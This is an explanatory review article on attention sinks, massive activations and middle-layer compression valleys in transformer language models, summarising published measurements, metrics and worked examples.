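# Attention sinks and compression valleys in transformer language models

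## How a transformer layer works, and how sinks and compression are measured

Attention sinks and compression valleys are two regularities in the inner workings of transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A transformer reads a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in every layer it computes, for each token, how much to draw on the tokens before it. These weights are its attention. An attention sink is a token that collects a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The share can be very large. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, one of Meta's open models, almost 80% of the attention falls on an opening marker that has no content at all, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues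 (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

A transformer language model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and updates it at each layer. In a compression valley, the vectors for a whole prompt collapse, by one common measure, towards a single direction in the middle layers and spread out again later. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) described the valley in *Layer by Layer*, and *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) shows the same high-low-high curve for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

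Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced both sinks and compression to massive activations, which are values in the first token's vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, have since trained models that keep their sinks when massive activations are almost gone, so sinks, at least, do not depend on them.

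### Tokens and the residual stream

Llama 2 7B is a convenient example because many later open models follow the Llama design. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through 32 layers, and then the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights until those probabilities fit real text.

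Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that if the training data had no BOS token, the end-of-sequence token usually takes its place when the model runs. Xiao and colleagues point out that Llama 2's developers added the BOS token before splitting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with a more or less random token. In most experiments on sinks, but not all, the first token is the BOS token.

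Each token keeps its own running vector from the first layer to the last, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), a group at Anthropic, introduced the name residual stream for this running vector in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer consists of two blocks, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and both update the stream in the same way:

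$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $d$ is the number of values in it, $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length and $F$ is the function the block computes. RMSNorm keeps each vector's direction but gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ in Llama 2 7B. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which the formula leaves out.

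This arrangement is called pre-norm because the rescaling comes before the block. The block receives a rescaled copy, while the stream itself stays unchanged, which matters a great deal for massive activations. If one token's vector is a hundred times longer than its neighbour's, the copies that enter the block have equal length, but the difference persists in the stream. Because blocks can only add to the stream, a huge value from an early block remains there until a later block adds a matching negative value. The older post-norm design rescales the stream after each addition, which stops any one vector from outgrowing the others for long. Gu and colleagues note that most large language models use pre-norm.

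The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's normalised vector by learned matrices, applies a nonlinear function in between, and adds the result to the stream. Tokens exchange information only through attention.

### Attention, and why the weights must go somewhere

An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 2 7B. A head multiplies each token's normalised vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights. Values carry the content that moves between tokens. To find how much token $t$ draws on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $t$'s query with $j$'s key, divides it by the square root of the head's dimension, and passes the scores through a function called softmax:

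$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(s_{ti})}$$

Most current models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but this does not affect the argument here. The head's output for token $t$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{tj} v_j$. A final matrix combines the outputs of all the heads, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

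The softmax denominator forces each token's attention weights to sum to one, so a head cannot assign zero attention overall. Suppose a token can see four tokens, including itself, and its query matches none of their keys, with a score of −10 for each. The softmax gives each one a weight of 0.25, as it would if all four scores were +10, because only differences between scores matter. The head then mixes something into the token's vector whether it is useful or not. Xiao and colleagues proposed this as the reason for sinks. The unneeded attention has to go to some token, and training can most easily direct it to the first tokens because nearly every later token can see them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys more than 200 studies, describes this explanation as widely discussed. It is only partial, because the constraint explains why a head that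 finds no relevant token must still put its weight somewhere, but not why that happens so often.

A large attention weight doesn't always move much content. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head can put 0.8 of its attention on the sink and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

The sum in the denominator runs only over $i \le t$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. The mask allows a model to learn next-token prediction at every position of a text at once without using the tokens it has to predict.

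The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention to itself is exactly 1 in every head of every layer, and it receives no information from the rest of the text. When the first token is always the same BOS marker, its vector at any given layer is the same for every prompt, so attending to it gives a head no information about the prompt's content.

### Sink score and sink rate

For a text of $T$ tokens, the weights of one head form a $T \times T$ matrix. Row $t$ holds the weights that token $t$ gives out, and column $j$ holds the weights that token $j$ receives. The rows sum to one, and the causal mask leaves everything above the diagonal at zero. The sink score of token $j$ in a head is the average of its column, and the sink rate of a layer with $H$ heads is the share of heads whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

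$$\text{sink-score}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{tj}, \qquad \text{sink-rate}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{sink-score}_j^{(h)} \ge \tau\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these formulas with $\tau = 0.3$. Here is an invented head on a text of four tokens:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
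|---|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| from token 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **sink score** | **0.775** | **0.100** | **0.075** | **0.050** |

The first column adds up to 3.1, which gives a score of 0.775, above the threshold of 0.3. If the layer has a second head in which every token attends only to itself, the first token's column in that head is 1, 0, 0, 0 and its score is 0.25, below the threshold. One of the two heads has a sink at the first token, so the layer's sink rate is 0.5.

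Four tokens are too few to measure sinks reliably. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, the first token receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 across the four positions. These average 0.52, so the head counts as having a sink even though it gives no token extra weight. On a text of 64 tokens, the same head scores 0.07 and no longer counts as having one.

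Greater length also has the opposite effect, because it adds terms to the softmax denominator. A token whose score $s$ is 5 points above all the others takes 98% of the weight among four visible tokens but only 13% among a thousand. Gu and colleagues, who devised the metric, observed that it tends to fall as texts get longer, and more steeply for stricter thresholds. They concede that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and still fairly insensitive to length, and fixed the length at 64 tokens for fair comparison. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used prompts of up to 1,024 tokens in their main experiment, so their sink rates are not quite comparable with those of Gu's group.

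The definitions differ in smaller ways too:

- Gu and colleagues average a column only over the tokens able to see it. The first token's score stays the same, but token 4 in the table would go from 0.05 to 0.2.
- They and Barbero and colleagues report one rate for the whole model, where Queipo-de-Llano's group reports one per layer.
- Sun and colleagues use the term sink ratio and count a head if any token in the first half of the text passes 0.3. Their figure therefore includes sinks that sit somewhere other than the first token.
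- The survey by Su and colleagues gives a criterion of another kind: a token is a sink if its column total exceeds the average column total by a large factor, for example 1,000. Since every row sums to one, the average column total is always exactly 1, and no token can pass that test in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

### Matrix-based entropy and anisotropy

Compression concerns the residual stream. Stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens at some layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. The singular values of $X$ describe how the rows spread over directions. Find the direction along which the rows have the greatest total squared extent, and call that total $\sigma_1^2$. Then do the same among the directions at right angles to it to get $\sigma_2^2$, and continue until nothing remains. Together the squares add up to the total squared length of all the rows, so each one can be written as a share:

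$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

$H(X)$ is the matrix-based entropy, in bits. The largest share, $p_1$, is the anisotropy. Entropy is zero when every vector lies along one line, and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 r$, when the vectors spread evenly over $r$ directions. There can be no more directions than tokens, so the entropy of a 1,024-token prompt is at most 10 bits. Skean and colleagues define the entropy through the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which are the squared singular values, so the two definitions agree.

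For example, a matrix might have three orthogonal rows, each of length 1. Because the rows are orthogonal, the singular values are the row lengths, so each share is 1/3. The anisotropy is 0.33 and the entropy is $\log_2 3$, about 1.585 bits.

Now make the first vector a hundred times longer and leave the other two alone. The squared lengths become 10,000, 1 and 1.

| | shares $p_j$ | anisotropy | entropy |
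|---|---|---|---|
| three equal vectors | 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 1.585 bits |
| one vector 100 times longer | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.003 bits |

The three vectors are still at right angles and just as easy to tell apart as before, even though by this measure the set has collapsed almost completely onto one line. Without the long vector, the remaining two have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two vectors. Three identical vectors would have an entropy of exactly zero, and in that case the differences between tokens really would have vanished. We therefore can't tell from a low entropy alone whether the tokens have become alike or one vector is much longer than the others.

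In a pre-norm model, RMSNorm would bring the three vectors back to equal length before an attention or feed-forward block reads them. The block's input would then have the full 1.585 bits of entropy, while the residual stream would still have 0.003.

The measurements also depend on which vectors go into the matrix. The compression valley was found in what Skean and colleagues call prompt entropy, which is computed from the tokens of a single prompt. They also calculate dataset entropy by averaging each prompt into one vector and comparing prompts with each other. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured anisotropy across layers and, separately, intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally. They pooled at least 4,096 vectors of Wikipedia text into each calculation. They also subtracted the average vector before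 computing singular values, which Queipo-de-Llano's formulas do not do. In the small case, subtracting the average raises the anisotropy of the three equal vectors from 1/3 to 1/2, because three points around their own centre span only two directions. With the long vector present, the anisotropy is above 0.999 either way.

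## Attention sinks and massive activations observed in trained models

Researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to save memory. When a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every new token. Window attention limits this growth by keeping only the most recent thousand or so tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that window attention fails abruptly when the first tokens of the text drop out of the cache.

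"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the model's cache. The test measured perplexity, a standard score for next-token prediction. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. Both caches were the same size, so cache size can't explain the difference.

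The opening words of a book are also little help in predicting a sentence a hundred pages later. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the first four tokens mattered by replacing them with line breaks, and the perplexity rose only to 5.60. Apparently, almost any content works as long as something occupies the first positions.

The attention weights suggest why. In Llama 2 7B, attention weights averaged over 256 short sentences show that heads in the first two layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, while heads in all later layers attend heavily to the first token. Deleting that token's key removes a large term from the softmax denominator. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8, the deletion multiplies every other weight by five. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream then adds five times as much, and this happens in many heads at once.

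The damage varies a lot between models. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 400,000 tokens of books, holding the total size of each model's cache fixed while they changed how many of the first tokens it contained:

| Perplexity with | no first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
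| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

They conclude that models generally need to keep about four initial tokens and that one or two are not enough. Their figures support this only for Llama 2 7B. In the other three models, keeping one initial token is enough to restore perplexity, and Falcon's perplexity rises by only about half when none are kept.

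StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens alongside the sliding window and numbers positions by their place in the cache rather than in the original text. With it, models from all four families maintained a stable perplexity on texts of 4 million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answered 91.4% of a long stream of easy science questions correctly, about the same as when it was given each question separately. With plain window attention, it got 0.1% right. A model using StreamingLLM still can't use anything that has left the cache.

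### A dedicated sink token

Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 spreads its sink over several positions because its training texts had no consistent first token. To test this, they trained three 160-million-parameter models from scratch with settings that differed only in how they treated the sink. The first was a standard model. The second used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. In the third, every training text began with the same placeholder token, whose starting vector the model could learn.

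The standard model had a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token in the cache and needed two to reach 18.05. The model with the extra 1 started at 19.90 and needed four to reach 18.01. The model with the placeholder needed only the placeholder to reach 18.01. Its heads attended to the placeholder in every layer, including the early layers where the standard model's attention stays local, and gave less attention to the other initial tokens. It also learned about as well as the standard model, for example scoring 45.6% against 45.2% on a set of easy science questions.

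This only modestly supports the suspicion, since the standard model was already within half a point of full recovery with one token. The two models differ more when the cache holds no first tokens. Perplexity rises to 27.87 for the standard model and 1,235 for the model with the placeholder, so giving a model a dedicated sink made it far more dependent on that one token.

### The size and location of massive activations

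Attention weights show where heads look, but not what is unusual about the token they look at. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the residual stream itself. They count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. These are the largest magnitudes they found in one layer of three models:

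| | largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

Massive activations can exceed 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. Sun, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold for calling an activation massive is loose. They count only four in Llama 2 7B, although the fifth-largest value is almost 800 times the median. In most cases the exact cut-off hardly matters, because the gap between massive activations and the rest is so wide. Llama 2 13B, for example, has two values above 700 and no others above 51.

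The massive activations always appear in the same few channels, or fixed coordinates, of the vector. In Llama 2 7B these are channels 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, and in Llama 2 13B they are 2100 and 4743. The tokens that have them vary more between models. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break in the text has them too, which is why there are four massive activations instead of two. Some other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and Phi-2, also have them on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

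For these measurements, Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the BOS token, so the first token was ordinary text. When they added it, the massive activations stayed in the same positions and channels in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but in Mixtral some moved to the BOS token. Instruction tuning also changed little, except that Mixtral lost its massive activations on line breaks.

Massive activations barely change with the input. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the average in magnitude, compared with about 1% in Llama 2 13B. For activations of ordinary size, the standard deviation is often larger than the average. We would expect the percentages to match if the two channels rise and fall together. Sun, Canziani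 and colleagues, a separate group, report that the affected channels do spike together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other.

Two values this large account for nearly all of the vector's length. Based on the averages above, they alone give the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B a length of about 2,970. The other 4,094 values would contribute a length of only 13 if they all had the median magnitude of 0.2.

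Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which people who compress models have known about for longer. An outlier feature is a channel with fairly large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is an enormous value at very few tokens. Using the usual definition of outlier features, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of them in the channels that carry massive activations.

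### Sinks and large values at the same tokens

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards, attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry them. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that, in the same model, attention stays local in the first two layers and then shifts to the first token. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations, and it is also the only strong sink.

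Before the softmax, attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores for a token with massive activations are slightly positive. These scores are not extreme, but the gap between them is enough for that token to receive most of the attention weight.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's vector in the residual stream is very long, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than makes up for the key's short length. RMSNorm removes differences in length before the keys are computed, so if massive activations do produce sinks, they must do so through the vector's direction.

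### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest activations block by block through models from the Llama and Qwen families. They give each attention and feed-forward block its own number, so layer 1 consists of blocks 1 and 2, and feed-forward blocks have even numbers. In every model, the largest activations jump within one or two early blocks, stay nearly level through most of the network, and drop back near the end.

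| | blocks in total | values enter at | values leave at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Blocks 4 and 8 are the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 4, the layers where Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B. These activations persist for 78% to 91% of the network's depth, so "middle layers" here means most of the model. In Llama 3 8B they last even longer, until the last block removes them.

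The middle blocks add values to these channels that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive activations, so in a pre-norm model the massive activations persist until the late blocks cancel them. Their initial rise is harder to explain. Every entry block in the table is a feed-forward block, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in that block's input controls whether a token's values become massive.

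### Almost any token becomes massive if it comes first

Xiao and colleagues tested only line breaks as substitutes for the first tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary, placing each token at the first position and checking whether it developed massive activations in the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did, or 99.65%. The share was 99.77% for Llama 3 8B, 99.93% for both Qwen3 models, and 98.40%, the lowest, for the two Qwen2.5 models. The same tokens rarely develop massive activations at later positions.

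The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their starting vectors are still close to their random values from before training, probably because the characters appeared so rarely in the training text. This suggests that these tokens are exceptions because they are untrained rather than because of what they mean.

The first token in a text almost always develops massive activations, whatever it means. Full stops and line breaks can develop them too, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a likely reason. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B, many heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before them. The first token can attend only to itself. In both cases, the token's vector develops almost independently of the rest of the text.

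### Sinks at later tokens

Sinks can also form at later tokens other than the first full stop. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) defined a sink as any token that receives several times the average attention, and found sinks at many later positions in classification and multiple-choice prompts. Most were in the middle layers. The first two layers spread attention more evenly, and the last layer focused on nearby tokens.

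Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that some of these later sinks behave differently from the one at the start of the text. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write long solutions to competition mathematics problems. At positions such as 1,120 and 9,530, tokens with little meaning had ordinary vectors up to layer 22. A feed-forward block there then made their vectors very long and nearly aligned them with the BOS token's vector. Heads started to attend to these tokens, though less strongly than to the BOS token. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They last from 2 to 22 layers, and longer vectors are associated with stronger and longer-lasting sinks.

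Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families for secondary sinks and found them in Qwen models and close relatives such as QwQ, but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. The sinks were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent in versions trained further on mathematics. The researchers looked for tokens whose vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the BOS token's, so they would have missed any sink whose vector points in a different direction.

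In the DeepSeek model, the attention that the BOS token receives falls towards the middle layers, and the secondary sinks appear around the layers where it is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the weaker BOS sink. The layers where they appear are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test whether secondary sinks would still form if the BOS sink stayed strong. It also leaves open how secondary sinks affect the text a model writes.

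### Models without a causal mask

The causal mask can't be the reason that attention sinks exist, because they also occur in BERT, a 2018 language model for analysing text that has no causal mask and lets every token see every other. Sun, Chen and colleagues point to work from 2019 onwards, well before the term "attention sink" existed, which found that BERT's heads concentrate on the marker that separates two pieces of text. The mask may still explain why the sink is usually the first token, and the standard explanation is that nearly every later token can see it.

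Diffusion language models also work without a causal mask. They start with a sequence of mask tokens and fill them in over many steps, fixing the highest-confidence predictions at each step. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) studied three of these models. In LLaDA, sinks form mainly on mask tokens and whitespace, and often hold their position for several steps before moving or vanishing. In Dream, which was built from an ordinary language model, sinks tend to start at the rightmost mask token and move left. In MMaDA, sinks mostly stay in place.

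Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved school mathematics problems:

| Problems solved with | no sinks blocked | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (ordinary) | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Dream 7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA 8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA 8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |

Blocking a single sink makes the ordinary model collapse but barely affects the diffusion models. Results on programming problems were similar. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model can postpone any token whose prediction suffers from the missing sink. The comparison is not quite even, however, because they chose which sinks to block in the diffusion models from the previous step's attention weights, so a sink that had since moved would not have been blocked. This can hardly explain the whole difference, since MMaDA's sinks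 mostly stay in place and it tolerated the loss of five. But some of the apparent robustness of LLaDA and Dream may come from blocking the wrong tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in two of the three image-processing models they examined most closely. These activations occurred at patches of the picture that varied from image to image.

### What inspection leaves open

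Massive activations and attention sinks occur on the same tokens, and in Llama 2 7B the sinks begin one layer after the massive activations appear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the two together in models ranging from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, so they are probably related. But we can't determine which came first by looking only at trained models. The massive activations might create the sinks. Heads might also learn to attend to a convenient token early in training, with the massive activations developing around that pattern later. Or both might result separately from the first token's isolation from the rest of the text.

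Sun, Chen and colleagues write that massive activations cause attention to gather on their tokens, but *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, questions whether massive activations are the main mechanism. It argues that they work together with attention sinks to limit the mixing of tokens.

It is just as hard to tell by inspection whether sinks or massive activations help a model. Xiao and colleagues showed that Llama 2 breaks down without its first tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that setting its massive activations to zero also breaks it, but setting them to their average values does not. Both results show that the model depends on these features, not that it is better for having them. A network can come to rely on anything that was present throughout its training. The small model with the placeholder token, for example,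 broke down without the placeholder, but even with it predicted text hardly better than the standard model. There are theoretical reasons to think that heads need somewhere to put unneeded attention, but finding out whether a model would be worse without a sink requires training one that never forms it.

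## Compression in the middle layers, and why measures of it disagree

Skean and colleagues came across the compression valley while studying which layers give the most useful vectors. People who use language models to search or sort texts usually take the vectors from the last layer, but the researchers found that earlier layers often worked better. To find out why, they computed several statistics of the vectors at every layer, including prompt entropy, the matrix-based entropy of the token vectors in a single prompt.

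### The valley in prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues used passages of at least 30 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Their entropy formula does not subtract the average vector or scale the vectors to the same length, so longer vectors affect the entropy more than shorter ones.

Entropy changes differently across the layers of three small language models. In Pythia 410M, an ordinary transformer that predicts the next token, it drops sharply in the middle layers. In BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words, it stays high throughout. Mamba 370M, which has no attention and instead carries a running state along the text, has a flatter curve than Pythia, without the deep dip.

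The valley develops during training. In checkpoints of Pythia 410M from steps 1 to 143,000, middle-layer entropy fell steadily, while the earliest layers changed little after the first phase of training. The valley is also deeper in larger models, at least among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

Unusual inputs also change the curve. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with repeats of other tokens from the same passage, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. Replacing them with random tokens from the whole vocabulary raised entropy, mostly in the first few layers. Longer prompts also had higher entropy, though each extra token added less. Later tokens can't affect the first token, so the drop caused by repetition suggests that ordinary tokens still contribute to the entropy at the bottom of the valley.

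Inside the layers, the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks showed only mild compression. The steep drop in entropy appeared after the model added a block's output to the residual stream. Skean and colleagues suggest that the residual path filters noise. A simpler possible explanation is that one very long vector lowers the entropy of the stream but not of the rescaled copies that the blocks take as input, which would produce the same pattern without any filtering. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the valley to such a vector, which belongs to the first token.

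### Next-token prediction as the suggested cause

Skean and colleagues explain the valley as an information bottleneck. The idea, from information theory, is that a good intermediate representation keeps what helps predict the output and discards the rest. On their account, a model that predicts text from left to right drops non-local detail in its middle layers and then expands the relevant features again. BERT processes the whole text at once, so it has less need to discard anything.

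Image models gave them a way to test whether the valley is peculiar to text. They examined five:

- ViT learns from labelled pictures.
- BEiT and MAE reconstruct hidden patches of a picture.
- DINOv2 learns to give altered versions of the same picture similar vectors.
- AIM predicts the next patch from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token.

Only AIM had the compression valley. The researchers conclude that the valley comes from autoregressive training rather than from the kind of data. In autoregressive training, a model predicts each piece of the data from the pieces before it.

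The image result shows that the valley isn't specific to language, but it comes from comparing one autoregressive model with four others that differ from it in several ways, so the training objective may not explain the difference. Mamba also learns by predicting the next token but has no deep valley, so that objective can't be sufficient by itself, and something about transformers must matter too.

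Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions of it made using LLM2Vec, a method that converts a language model into a tool for producing text vectors, partly by letting every token attend in both directions. The version with only unsupervised extra training had higher prompt entropy than the original, but the version with a further supervised phase had lower entropy. This comparison also suggests that one-way attention is not what keeps entropy low. If it were, we would expect entropy to rise in both versions.

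Skean and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, a version trained further on chain-of-thought solutions, which write out the intermediate steps of a problem. The mathematics model had higher prompt entropy and varied less from one example to the next. The researchers infer that this kind of finetuning leads a model to keep more of the context. But Qwen 2.5-Math also received extra pretraining on mathematics, which may explain the difference. They plotted the comparison against text length rather than layer depth, so it doesn't show whether the valley became shallower. They leave the cause of the compression to future research.

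### An earlier sign in anisotropy

In 2023, Razzhigaev and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in anisotropy, the share of the vectors' squared length that lies along their strongest direction. In models that process text from left to right, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, anisotropy was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. In BERT and similar models, it was roughly even across layers.

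A peak in anisotropy and a dip in entropy are nearly the same thing. If 90% of the squared size lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over 99 others, the entropy is 1.1 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if all 100 directions had equal shares. The two measures also changed in consistent ways during training. Anisotropy grew and then levelled off as Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B trained, while Skean's group saw entropy fall in the middle layers of a smaller Pythia.

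Razzhigaev and colleagues also found the greatest concentration in the middle layers, even though, unlike Skean's group, they pooled tokens and subtracted the average. So centring the vectors does not remove the pattern.

### Intrinsic dimension often rises where entropy falls

Intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally, gives a different picture. The usual estimators work from distances between neighbours. The simplest, TwoNN, uses the distance $r_1$ from each of $n$ points to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest:

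$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{r_{2,i}}{r_{1,i}}\right]^{-1}$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. When $d$ is large, a slightly larger radius includes many more points, so a point's second neighbour is only slightly farther away than its first. The estimated dimension is 10.5 if the second neighbour is typically 10% farther away, and 20.5 if it is typically 5% farther. Another estimator, GRIDE, also compares more distant neighbours, because noise can distort the shortest distances.

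In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues applied TwoNN mainly to transformers trained on proteins and images. They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image into one vector. In their largest protein model, the dimension peaked at about 32 in the first third of the network, stayed between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, then rose again near the end. Their largest image model also reached 32 early, dropped to 22 at about 40% of its depth, and then had a second, lower peak. The middle of these networks therefore looks fairly compressed. A preliminary test of Llama 2 70B on text gave a messier curve with three peaks.

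Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran the fuller test on text. They used five 32-layer language models of roughly 7 billion parameters each, and short sequences from books, Wikipedia and a broad collection of web and other text. They kept only the last token's vector from each sequence, because under a causal mask only that vector can contain information from the whole sequence. They estimated the dimension from 10,000 sequences at a time.

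The estimated intrinsic dimension had a clear peak in all five models. In Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the final layer. Even the highest estimates were in the tens, for vectors of 4,096 numbers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) likewise reports an intrinsic dimension of only 1–3% of the vector's width in six smaller models.

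In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replicated the peak with 100-word sequences and six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the models were newer versions or came from families that the earlier study had not covered. Every model had a peak in its middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another in their late layers.

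The peak seems to depend on the text making sense. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their source texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer, and an untrained Pythia model had no peak. Baroni and colleagues found that grammar also affects the dimension. Sentences that nest four clauses with "that" had a higher dimension than the same sentences with the clauses joined by "and". The difference was weaker with three clauses and small or absent with two.

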